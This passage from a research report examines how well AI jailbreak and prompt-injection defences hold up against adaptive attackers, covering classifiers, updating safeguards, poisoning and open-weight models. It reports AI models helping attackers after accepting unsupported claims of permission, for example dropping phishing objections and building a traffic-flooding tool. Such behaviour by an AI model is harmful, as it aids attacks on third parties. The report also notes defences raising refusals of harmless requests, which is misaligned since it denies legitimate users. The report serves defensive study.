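| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a defence that did nothing would have got a perfect score against it on that model.

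The 90% figure also depends on the model. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues expect attackers with a larger budget would do much better. PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but with it running, the model completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

Contestants beat all 40 of the contest's challenges. On 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the contestants collectively beat every one, the best individual beat 75% and the search beat 69%. Automated attackers have since improved. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, reports that OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red had a higher success rate than human testers by July 2026.

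Most submissions to the contest failed. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions worked without a defence and 0.4% worked against MELON. An attacker would need about 28 times as many tries to get past MELON, which could matter a great deal in practice. But Nasr and colleagues count a defence as broken if any adaptive attack defeats it. The contest rates are noisy. On another Gemini model, attackers succeeded 23.8% of the time with PromptGuard on and 9.3% with it off, probably because different people made the attempts or tried harder.

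### Why fixed tests overstate protection

Developers usually train or tune a defence on known attacks, and the test list often contains the same attacks or close variants. The shuffled malware collections made detectors look better than they were in much the same way.

Old attacks also stop working for reasons unrelated to the defence. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) set aside two common lists of harmful requests because the requests succeeded only 0.7% and 2.2% of the time against their undefended models, which left almost nothing for a defence to improve.

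Some developers had also tried automated attacks, but mostly general-purpose ones not adjusted to the defence. Adjusted attacks can take a while to work. Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker had almost no success against Data Sentinel at first, then found a few prompts that partly worked and refined them rapidly. A tester who stopped early would have concluded that the defence held. The team noticed no completely new strategy among those the automated search found, so the attacks didn't have to be original.

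The team left out defences that make the model plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Hidden instructions then arrive too late to change the plan, so most of the team's attacks would certainly have failed. These defences suit only some tasks, and they are hard to apply to jailbreaks, where the attacker writes the whole request.

### Trying again, and adding layers

"Adaptive" testing usually combines learning from failed attempts with making more of them. Bayoumi and colleagues separated the two. They tested small open models on 300 harmful requests, first with one fixed prompt per request and then with an attacker that had ten tries. Their strongest defence added protective instructions to every request and had the model review its own answer before releasing it.

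On the model Qwen, attack success rose from 34.0% to 74.3% with no defence and from 9.7% to 45.0% with both layers. The researchers then hid the model's replies from the attacker and repeated the test on 100 requests. The attacker still succeeded on 70 with no defence and 41 with both layers. Most of the rise therefore came from repeated tries, which a developer can limit. Ten independent tries with a 9.7% chance each would have produced at least one success 64% of the time, so some requests evidently kept failing.

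On a test of harmless requests with deliberately alarming wording, the layers raised the refusal rate from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on the other model, Llama. An earlier version tried to avoid this by applying the protection only to requests that a classifier rated as risky. The classifier misclassified 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those accounted for 73% of all successful attacks.

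How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the first. Suppose two layers see the same prompts and let through shares p₁ and p₂ of them, and r is the correlation between their failures. The share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers of safeguards each let through 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do.

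Alotaibi and Ahmed, who set out this formula, couldn't show that any two of their seven safeguards failed independently. The correlations were no clearer than the one between two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model, and much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Five of the seven safeguards had no measurable effect on the main attack. One of the five, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, was good at telling ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones but blocked none of the prompts the attack had reworked. All these results come from attackers who knew the defence, so they don't show how well the layers would work against attackers who had to guess what it was.

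Commercial models also look weaker when testers can continue the conversation. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study of closed models, found that single-message and multi-message tests ranked the models differently. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that Cisco researchers had got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. Claude had meanwhile blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control during a hantavirus outbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* showed that automated attacks can generate universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

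### What laboratory tests leave out

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that most real attackers lack. The automated search had access to the classifiers' confidence scores, and the trained attacker received the section of each research paper that explained the defence. On the model Llama 3.3, the search beat the MELON defence 76% of the time without information about how it worked and 95% of the time with full information. The team assumed plentiful computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much computing that would take.

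No developer was monitoring the attackers' accounts. A typical successful search took 14 to 46 queries against the defended versions of Gemini and 38 to 110 against those of GPT-5 Mini. A developer that closed accounts after a few flagged requests could interrupt many searches of that length, as Pfister and colleagues estimated for their password game. But monitoring counts only the attempts it detects, and attackers can open more accounts. They can also test attacks privately on a classifier that anyone can download, as they can with the Sigma rules. And an attacker who hides instructions in a web page may have no account with the developer.

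Developers can fairly reply that a jailbreak that succeeds in a test may be of little practical use to an attacker. A tester counts a success when a judge decides that one answer is harmful, while someone building a weapon needs many correct answers and the skill to use them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability the attacker gains, how broadly the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A technique that took hundreds of queries to produce one answer would presumably get a low grade.

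Attackers may not need to adapt once a jailbreak is public. *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI's test of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every dangerous area tested, including chemical and biological weapons. A public jailbreak for the previous model worked without any changes because nobody had fixed the weakness it exploited.

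### Prompt logs from real attackers

AI coding tools keep a record of the user's prompts on the machine where they run, and careless attackers leave these records behind. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of a large collection of these records.

Talos found no sophisticated techniques for tricking the models. Most of the time, the attacker claimed to have permission and the model went ahead. Some attackers did more, such as hiding the overall purpose of their work, but even these more elaborate operations relied on plain language.

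In one log, the operator of a bulk email system asked whether the mailing was legal. The model replied that it was close to phishing and cited the CAN-SPAM Act's ban on deceptive headers. The operator then claimed to be emailing members of their own old service. The model accepted this, withdrew its objections and suggested an innocent explanation for database names that contradicted the claim.

Refusals sometimes held. Models asked several would-be vulnerability hunters for proof of authorisation, and one model refused to run an attack on a live website. Other refusals came too late or only led the attacker to switch models. One model repeatedly objected to requests from a person who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, but only after it had built the basic tool for flooding websites with traffic. A Spanish-speaking attacker spent a long time arguing with one model, then switched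 to an uncensored one that did the work.

The attackers' skill affected the results more than the safeguards did. Novices produced tools that worked poorly and couldn't repair them, while experts built effective systems for breaking into networks. Even an attacker whom Talos rates as a novice-to-intermediate developer assembled a list of 9,180 target computers and collected data from 54. Talos's Biasini tells companies, "Don't trust model guardrails," in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

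Judging by the logs, attackers seeking help with hacking have needed to adapt very little. Updating the safeguards faster wouldn't solve this by itself. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems, may send the same request as a criminal, so a classifier can't use the wording to determine which of them has permission. The developer would have to check who the user is or what they are authorised to attack. Telling legitimate users from attackers should be easier for biological weapons, since almost nobody has a legitimate reason to ask for a complete recipe, though requests about much of the underlying biology are as ambiguous as those about hacking.

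Talos gives no overall success rate, and its collection probably over-represents careless attackers. The collection also can't show how many people gave up after a refusal, leaving nothing worth studying, or how many later lost their accounts. Although the logs are good evidence that simple methods often work, they provide only weak evidence of how often safeguards stop people.

### Current break rates

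Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs the same tests on 54 models for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The tracker reports the chance that a single attempt, which may be one message or a longer conversation, gets past the safeguards. The table shows three models that Gray Swan added in November 2026. The last column is a calculation for ten attempts, assuming they are independent.

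| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Biological, at least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 25% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 29% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 47% |

The last column assumes that attempts are independent, so it could be wrong in either direction. Repeating similar attempts usually gains less than that assumption implies, as it did on Qwen, while an attacker who learns from each failure may gain more. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but it takes its attacks from earlier contests, and an attacker today could look for new ones.

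In live contests, people can adapt their attacks as they go. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes when it reopened its contests in October. In the contest of 16 to 27 November, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Davies attributes what progress developers have made to effort and investment in safeguards, and sees no evidence so far that models become robust mainly by getting smarter.

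Gray Swan reports that 1,179 of the 4,508 participants in the jailbreaking contest broke a model at least once, averaging 133 breaks each. About three-quarters never succeeded, even though they had chosen to enter such a contest. The average success rate of 2.8% per attempt doesn't show how unevenly the breaks were spread across participants.

All these rates describe safeguards only at the time of testing, because developers can change a model's safeguards without releasing a new model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its biosecurity test vary from day to day, which SecureBio takes as evidence that developers are modifying their safeguards between tests.

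## Do AI safeguards that are updated hold up better?

Some newer safeguards take longer to break, as we would expect if updating helps. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests on biological misuse, the time needed rose from ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for a later one, both released between 2024 and 2025. But the Institute's experts still broke every system they tested, including the ones that had improved most.

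### The UK's jailbreak times

The Institute credits the progress to layers of protection that several companies added, including new safety training and real-time monitoring, and to faster repair of universal jailbreaks. It doesn't separate their effects, so its results don't show that updating alone produced the extra seven hours. The testers also help strengthen the systems they test. Davies, who leads the team, says it worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its classifiers, reporting attacks and helping fix them.

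Some developers have improved much less than others. In late 2025, Davies and his team needed about 30 minutes to break some of the latest models and about five hours to break others. The gap remained in July 2026, when *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that two of four models withstood attack and the other two were each broken for under $300.

Making a model more capable does little to protect it. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' robustness in a public attack contest with their scores on GPQA, a hard science test. Those scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). More capable models did slightly better on average, but a more capable model can be easier to attack if its developer doesn't improve the monitoring too, because the model may be able to process a language or encoding that the monitor can't.

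A newer result suggests that protection has spread beyond biology. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) reported that Davies's team broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. In his 2025 talk, Davies had described a model whose safeguards against harmful requests outside biology took about ten minutes to break. The comparison is rough because the two tests may have covered different requests.

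The testers' tools have changed too. The New York Times reported that the team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to another chatbot to get anthrax instructions from it. If experts can now make more attempts per hour than they could in 2024, six hours in 2026 could represent a stronger defence than seven hours did earlier.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic designed its constitutional classifiers to be easy to update. Staff write each classifier's rules, called a constitution, in plain language. A language model uses the rules to generate many example conversations, some disguised in the style of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. To cover a new kind of request, staff can rewrite the rules and generate new examples before anyone has used such a request in an attack.

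*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts on a prototype, 183 people failed to find a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. The team then built a more practical version, which cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration of the system for a week, and four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

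Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) corrected a weakness in that design. The original output classifier evaluated the model's answer without the request, so it could miss harm that was apparent only from the two together. The new classifier evaluates the whole exchange. Running a large classifier on everything would take a lot of compute, so a lighter check based on the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the large classifier.

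| Version | Result of human attacks | Harmless traffic refused | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | One universal jailbreak in the public demonstration | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 23.7% |
| January 2026 | No universal jailbreak and one serious weakness in 1,700 hours | 0.05% | About 1% |

A safeguard can therefore become cheaper and less intrusive while getting harder to break. But most of this gain came from a better design, and the two versions were tested differently, so the figures don't show how much regular retraining alone would have achieved.

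The lead didn't last long. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated technique that beat constitutional classifiers and other defences. The technique triggers many blocks before it succeeds, so developers may be able to stop it by looking for patterns across requests. Anthropic has continued to retrain its classifiers, including those for Fable 5.

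### Learning from a few examples

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a way for developers to learn quickly from jailbreaks they failed to anticipate. When the developer sees a new jailbreak, a language model writes many similar ones, and the developer trains a filter on the whole set. After one example of each jailbreak strategy, the best filter cut the success rate more than 240-fold on further examples of the same strategies and more than 15-fold on less similar variants.

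The attacks came from a fixed collection, so no attacker could respond to the new filter. The developer also has to notice the jailbreak first. This approach suits harms that require many successful requests, because the filter can interrupt the attacker partway. It is less useful when one answer is enough to cause harm.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the detection of new attacks. Their small filter flags prompts that look unlike its training data, then trains on them as jailbreaks. They tested it on ten known types of attack. The updated filter reached its best performance on a type new to it after a median of two examples, though the slowest type took 38. Copies that received no updates did not improve on the same prompts. As in the rapid-response study, the attacks did not change in response to either version.

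The test also made updating look easier than it would be in practice. Just over half of the prompts used to test the alarm were jailbreaks, and Yang and colleagues' figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary ones. At that rate, if one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, the alarm would flag about 35 ordinary prompts for each real attack. The team trained the filter only on jailbreaks that the alarm had correctly identified, so no false alarms entered the training data.

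Two examples may also have been enough because the filter learned too simple a rule. One of the ten attack types relies on a less widely spoken language. A filter could score perfectly on that type by flagging everything in that language as dangerous, and the test included no harmless prompts that would have exposed this.

### Frozen and updated copies against an adaptive attacker

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the ideal comparison, in which a frozen and an updated copy of one safeguard face attackers who can respond. Its system leaves the AI model unchanged. After each conversation, another copy of the same model checks the whole exchange for harm. If it finds any, the system writes a general policy describing what to check for and how to respond next time, and files it under any broader policy that covers it. Before the model handles a later request,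 the system adds up to three relevant policies, along with the broader ones above them, to the model's instructions.

In one test, an automated attacker that revised its prompts after seeing the model's replies succeeded 23.4% of the time against the model with no defence. It succeeded 13.4% of the time when the policy library was frozen after the first 100 harmful requests, and 9.4% when the library kept updating. The frozen library provided most of the protection, and further updates cut the remaining successes by about 30%.

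This is some of the most direct evidence that updating helps, but it comes from a single run. In the study's main experiment, the same kind of attack on the same undefended model succeeded only 15.6% of the time, a difference Le and colleagues attribute to how the two tests count successes. Even so, the four-point gap between the frozen and updated libraries could easily change if somebody repeated the test.

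The main experiment compared the updating system with four fixed defences that also differed from it in design. The table shows how often two automated attackers succeeded.

| Model and attacker | No defence | Best fixed defence | Updating defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
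| GLM-5.2, X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The updated defence has a large advantage on DeepSeek's model, which was the easiest to attack, but an advantage of only two to three points on Kimi K3. Some of the advantage probably comes from the defence's design rather than the updates, since the frozen library also did well.

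Successful attacks also took more attempts against the updating defence. In one series of 100 harmful requests to DeepSeek's model, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 with no defence, after a median of three attempts. With the updating defence, it succeeded on ten, after a median of 11.5. The extra attempts would make attackers easier to detect through account monitoring. However, the defence learns only from attacks that work, so somebody has to get a harmful answer before it can improve. That may be acceptable for most misuse, but it is a poor way to improve defences against requests for help with weapons.

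### One update and 38 evasions

In *CAITLYN*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection against AI agents. Their defence starts with a library of 24 rules and other checks. When an attack gets through, a language model drafts a new rule. A testing program accepts the rule if it matches every sample of the attack and flags no more than one of five harmless samples. This test is lenient on false positives, so a further filter removes rules that are too broad.

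The team tried 200 new attacks on three agents. With the original library, between 77% and 80% succeeded, about the same as with no defence. With the updated library, 39% did. Both libraries were tested against the same attacks, but half of the 200 had also been available as examples for the update. Almost all the improvement came from three of the nine attack types, which made up 75 of the 200 attacks. The new rules stopped nearly all of those 75. Four other types still succeeded at least 83% of the time.

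Writing useful rules proved difficult. Of 77 attempts at an update, 59 produced no rules. The other 18 produced 24 rules, of which only four passed the final filter.

Liang and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which the nine attack types arrived one after another and the team kept 100 attacks out of the updates. The frozen library detected 16 of those 100 attacks and the updated one detected 30, with no increase in false positives. But 10 of the 14 extra detections were of a type that had never succeeded against any of the agents, even those without defenses, so a detection score can improve with little gain in safety.

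In the last experiment, the attacker was a language model that could read the four new rules. It had up to five tries at rewriting each of 113 attacks that the updated library had blocked. In 50 of them, the rules matched the attack's target, which the test didn't allow the model to change. The model got 38 of the other 63 past the rules. The team then fed those 38 back to the system, and after one update the rules covered all of them again, while the false positive rate rose from 0.4% to 2.0%.

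The team tested the defence on the same 38 attacks the defence had learned from, so the result shows only that it can fix a weakness it has already seen. The attacker didn't get another turn, so the test didn't measure how well the new rule would handle the next rewrite. The rewriter needed at most five tries per attack, while the system's default settings allow at most one update an hour and ten a day. In a longer contest, the attacker could move first each time and would probably be faster than the defence.

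### False alarms, forgetting and poisoned updates

The increase in false positives from 0.4% to 2.0% means the safeguard now blocks 20 of every thousand harmless requests, up from four. If every later update raised the rate by the same amount, ten more would bring it to 18%. There is no reason to expect such a steady rise, but an operator who judges each update only by the attacks it stops could easily miss a gradual increase.

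Le and colleagues found a similar drawback in their system. They applied a library of 14 policies, learned from 11 harmful conversations, to harmless tasks. The model refused 5.1% of them, up from none, and its score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%. When the library kept updating during the harmless tasks, the score fell to 63.1%. The judge had misclassified some legitimate tasks as harmful, and the system then wrote policies that blocked similar work. The malware detectors that trained on their own wrong labels had the same problem.

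Updates can also make a filter worse at what it could already do. When Yang and colleagues retrained their whole filter on new jailbreaks, its F1 score on ordinary prompts was 80%, compared with 85% when they adjusted only a small part of it. They also trained one copy on all ten attack types, one after another, and it caught every test attack. But they tested each type just after training the filter on it, so their results don't show whether it still caught the first type after being trained on the tenth.

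Adding separate rules, as CAITLYN does, avoids this kind of forgetting as long as the rules remain. But CAITLYN limits the number of active rules and retires unused ones. An attacker could then bring back an old method, as spammers may have done when SpamAssassin dropped some of its older rules.

Attackers can influence a defence that learns from what users send it. They could submit fake attacks that resemble ordinary requests, so that the next update blocks honest users. They could also try to get a faulty rule into a shared library. Liang and colleagues leave sharing between installations off by default and require human experts to check shared rules, but they didn't test these precautions against an attacker. Le and colleagues cite research in which poisoned memories compromised agents that learn from experience.

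The AI Security Institute, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reported in October 2025 that data poisoning may be easier than people had believed. About 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of several sizes. This suggests that a small share of bad data can matter, but the experiment concerned the original training of language models, so it doesn't give a rate for safeguard updates.

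Checking updates more carefully leaves a system exposed to new attacks for longer. When CAITLYN writes a rule without a sample of the attack, the rule must first pass a trial period in which it can't block anything. A developer could instead deploy rules at once and withdraw those that cause trouble, but then the mistakes would affect its customers.

### Models that nobody can patch

All these methods require someone to control the running system, and a developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights. Le and colleagues tested their defence on open-weight models, but it would protect only systems whose operators chose to install it. A developer can release a safer version later but can't recall the copies people already have.

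The UK AI Security Institute has therefore seen less progress on open-weight models. In Davies's results, they were about 15 times easier to break than well-defended closed models. One possible remedy is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The Institute reports early evidence that this can work while preserving harmless abilities, but says it is unclear how precise or effective the method will be in practice. Developers would have to filter the data correctly before release, and users could still supply some of the missing knowledge themselves.

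Open-weight models also limit what updating a closed model's safeguards can achieve. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. If so, a closed model's safeguards can keep a dangerous capability out of general reach for roughly that long, unless the developers of open models also find a way to withhold it. The UK AI Security Institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer", in which governments and companies can prepare for wider access. Updating a classifier faster helps protect the closed model during those months, but it doesn't delay the release of an open model with the same capability.

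## Which fixed rules lasted, and does the pattern carry over to AI?

Card networks' rules against illegal sales still hurt spammers long after the networks wrote them, while filters for suspicious words needed constant repair. A spammer can reword a message in seconds but needs at least days to find another bank. This suggests that a fixed rule may last if it targets something attackers find hard to replace, and fail if it targets a surface feature that they can easily change and still get what they want.

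We say a rule lasts if it keeps stopping the kind of attack it was written for. Chip cards have lasted by this definition because copying a card is now nearly useless, even though fraudsters took more from remote purchases. To avoid circular reasoning, we also have to judge the cost of replacement separately from how long the rule survived.

### The Pyramid of Pain

People who track computer intruders have used a similar idea for over a decade. David Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) ranks the clues that reveal an intruder by how much trouble defenders cause the intruder when they act on them. Bianco wrote it after the security company Mandiant published a detailed report on one hacking group. He saw people discuss the report's long list of web domains much more than its data on how the group's tools behaved.

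The lowest level of the pyramid is a file's hash, a short code computed from its exact contents. Changing a single bit produces a new hash. Internet addresses come next, and a competent attacker can switch them easily. Domain names are slightly harder to change, since someone must register and pay for them, and a new one can take a day or two to work everywhere.

Above these are traces that an attacker's software leaves on a network or machine, such as a misspelt program name. To remove one, the attacker has to find what gave the software away and change it. Blocking a whole tool makes more work for the attacker, who must find or write another and learn to use it. At the top are attackers' working habits, which they can change only by retraining. Bianco thinks that attackers who keep losing their methods at this level would have to give up or start from scratch, and that many would find giving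 up attractive.

In slides for a 2014 talk with the same title, Bianco describes a security team that kept encountering the same tool for more than a year. The attackers could easily change the part that handled network traffic, but they never changed the core. The team eventually noticed a distinctive signal from the core and could then detect the tool reliably. This is one anecdote, and the pyramid is based on experience and includes no prices or failure rates. Bianco also assumes that defenders respond quickly to what they detect, so he isn't describing rules that work unattended.

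Durable rules can also cause more false positives. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, part of the American research organisation MITRE, has adapted the pyramid to score detection rules. It notes that a rule based on a file's hash is precise but misses a copy altered by one byte. A rule that looks for a tool is harder to evade, but if the tool comes with the operating system, the rule will also flag ordinary administrators who use it. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) therefore aims for rules that are both robust and accurate.

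### Why a higher cost deters some attackers

A defence with a known bypass can still deter people who attack for money. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* argues that for an attack to be worthwhile, a criminal's average gain must exceed his average cost, counting failed attempts and the work of turning stolen access into cash. Many technically feasible attacks therefore never happen. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) describes guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs. Such guesses might open an occasional bank account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

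Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, put a value on a secret software flaw that a thief can use against one victim after another:

value of the flaw = (s × L − c × F) / d

Here s is the chance that a theft succeeds, L is the loot, c is the chance of conviction and F is the cost of punishment. The last term, d, is the chance that one use of the flaw reveals it and leads to a fix, so the thief gets 1/d uses on average.

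Suppose a theft succeeds half the time and yields $1,000, with a 1% chance of a punishment equivalent to a $10,000 loss. Each theft is worth $400 on average. If each theft has a 5% chance of exposing the flaw it relies on, the thief can expect 20 thefts and $8,000. If defenders double that chance to 10%, he can expect ten thefts and $4,000. A thief who would have to spend $5,000 to find the flaw then has no reason to look for it, even though it still exists.

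The same formula shows who won't be deterred. Schechter and Smith assume that thieves avoid attacks they expect to lose money on, but say that terrorists may not. Also, d affects only later uses, so someone who needs a single success gets the same value from the flaw whether d is 5% or 10%. But for a project that needs 20 uses in a row, raising d from 5% to 10% cuts the chance that the flaw survives long enough from 38% to 14%.

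*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* applies the argument about attackers' effort to AI. It combines an estimate of how much time novices would spend on a harmful project with an estimate of how likely they are to succeed in that time. Safeguards reduce the risk by using up some of that time. But the estimate of time spent has to come largely from expert judgement, because there is very little data on how long people would keep trying to build a weapon of mass destruction before giving up.

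### Cases that don't fit

Some surface rules have lasted well. A spam filter from 2002 still caught 57% of the largest group of messages in an archive running to 2010. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* offers an explanation. It found that mass attackers tend to use only one flaw in each version of a program, and they have no reason to change while that flaw still brings in enough victims. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* found similar inertia among people who try jailbreaks. A surface rule can therefore be worth keeping against casual attackers.

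Other rules failed even though they targeted something that should be hard for attackers to change. Sigma's detection rules describe malicious actions, so many of them should sit near the top of Bianco's pyramid, but researchers fully evaded 38% of Sigma's rules without changing what the attacks did.

Sellers of counterfeit goods also found a way to obstruct the test purchases used in complaints to the card networks. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes payment middlemen who filter out suspected test purchases and share blacklists of the buyers. Replacing a bank account was still expensive, so they made it harder for investigators to find the account.

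A rule can also last but achieve less than expected, because attackers find another way to reach the same goal. The EU's extra check on payments still stops most people who have only a stolen card number, so fraudsters persuade the cardholder to pay instead. The American ban on structuring targets behaviour that launderers can't easily give up, but it also caught many people whose money was legal.

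The hypothesis holds with two amendments. The rule has to detect the thing that is hard for attackers to change, not just one outward sign of it, and enforcement can't depend on evidence that attackers can easily hide. Whether a durable rule reduces harm depends on how hard the attackers' next-best route is. These conclusions come from well-known successes and failures. Researchers had reasons to write about those cases, so a tally of them would prove little.

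A rule that relies on attacks being expensive can also fail if they become cheaper, even if no one finds a flaw in the rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites some evidence that getting around AI safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them.

### How AI misuse compares

| | Spam | Malware | Payment fraud | AI jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker feedback | Test messages show what gets through | Attackers can test products and public rules in private | A payment succeeds or fails at once | A reply within seconds |
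| Attacks defenders see | Billions of messages | Nearly 300,000 new Android samples a month | 3.2 million British remote purchase cases in 2025 | Many attempts, but very few known cases of grave misuse |
| Harm from one success | Usually trivial | From a nuisance to the shutdown of a company | £132 on average for British remote purchases, far more for some scams | Usually little, but possibly many deaths |
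| Ability to patch | Fast, on the provider's servers | Fast for detectors, often slow for flawed software | Fast for a bank's models, years for cards and terminals | Fast on hosted models once the developer knows, impossible for copies of open-weight models |
| Displacement | New wording, domains and senders | New file types and software flaws | Remote purchases, tricked payers and foreign transfers | Weaker or open-weight models |

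The attackers behave in similar ways. Piet and colleagues describe JailbreakChat, a public website where users uploaded jailbreaks and voted on which ones worked from early 2023 to 2024. DW reports that researchers monitoring extremist Telegram channels saw people sharing prompts, coordinating ways to get answers from chatbots and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

The most detailed account concerns Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, the researcher Antonia Jülich interviewed 27 former members, who described using six competing chatbots. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* adds that foreign operatives ran training sessions between 2023 and 2025 that included jailbreaking, and that one session was for 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. These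 are former members' recollections, but accounts from two rival factions agree on the training. Timm and colleagues warn that if one model refuses a group's requests, the group can try another.

Ordinary criminals, like spammers, seem to have to keep finding new workarounds. Particle.news' *Major Study Finds Generative AI Has Yet to Transform Cybercrime* summarises a study of 97,895 threads on underground forums, which found that most jailbreaks worked only briefly. This is a second-hand summary, and people with a working jailbreak may not discuss it on a forum.

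The defenders' positions are much less similar. British banks lose hundreds of millions of pounds to card fraud every year and stay in business. They can also limit a loss afterwards, because most bank transfers are reversible, as *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* points out. An AI developer can't take back instructions for a weapon once a model has given them. The article adds that if an attacker's gain is unlimited, or an attack costs nothing, the economic argument no longer applies and defenders can't safely neglect any weakness. Someone willing to die for a cause may place an almost unlimited value on success.

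Rare misuse is also hard to tell from false alarms. Spam filters learn from millions of labelled examples, but developers may never get one of a successful weapons project. Misuse can go unnoticed for years. Jülich told AFP, in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that terrorist groups had adopted AI much faster and more systematically "than we thought", and the training she describes began in 2023.

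However, many dangerous projects need long, detailed help, which gives defenders more than one chance to interrupt. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says he doubted for most of a decade that anyone could make models robust, but now thinks defenders can have the advantage against this kind of request. He says even a jailbroken model usually spells out the harmful plan in its written reasoning, where a second system can read it. Bianco would put that sort of clue high on his pyramid, but defenders can use it only if developers keep building models that reason in readable text.

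The record of spam and fraud therefore helps predict which rules attackers will get around, but it is a poor guide to how many failures are acceptable. A rule that makes misuse unprofitable may be enough for scams and routine hacking. For weapons, the same rule could deter 99% of attackers and still fail at its main purpose.

### Identity checks, logging and limits on access

An identity check for risky uses verifies who the customer is, so it doesn't need to recognise any particular jailbreak. In the attackers' prompt logs, models often accepted unsupported claims of permission, a weakness that an identity check would address. How long the check lasts depends on what the attacker would have to replace. Attackers can get a new email address for almost nothing. Faking a verified position at a laboratory is hard, though a criminal could still steal or borrow the account of someone who has one.

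Anthropic blocks accounts based in China, but Gleave says that everyone he knows there has a Claude account, because resellers supply them. He suggests requiring a deposit of perhaps $500, with banned users losing whatever they hadn't spent. The example safety case defines a novice as someone with less than $30,000, which would cover deposits on fewer than 60 accounts. A state could easily afford more. Gleave reports no trial of the idea. Deposits would probably deter people who make many attempts, but wouldn't stop someone with a jailbreak that works the first time.

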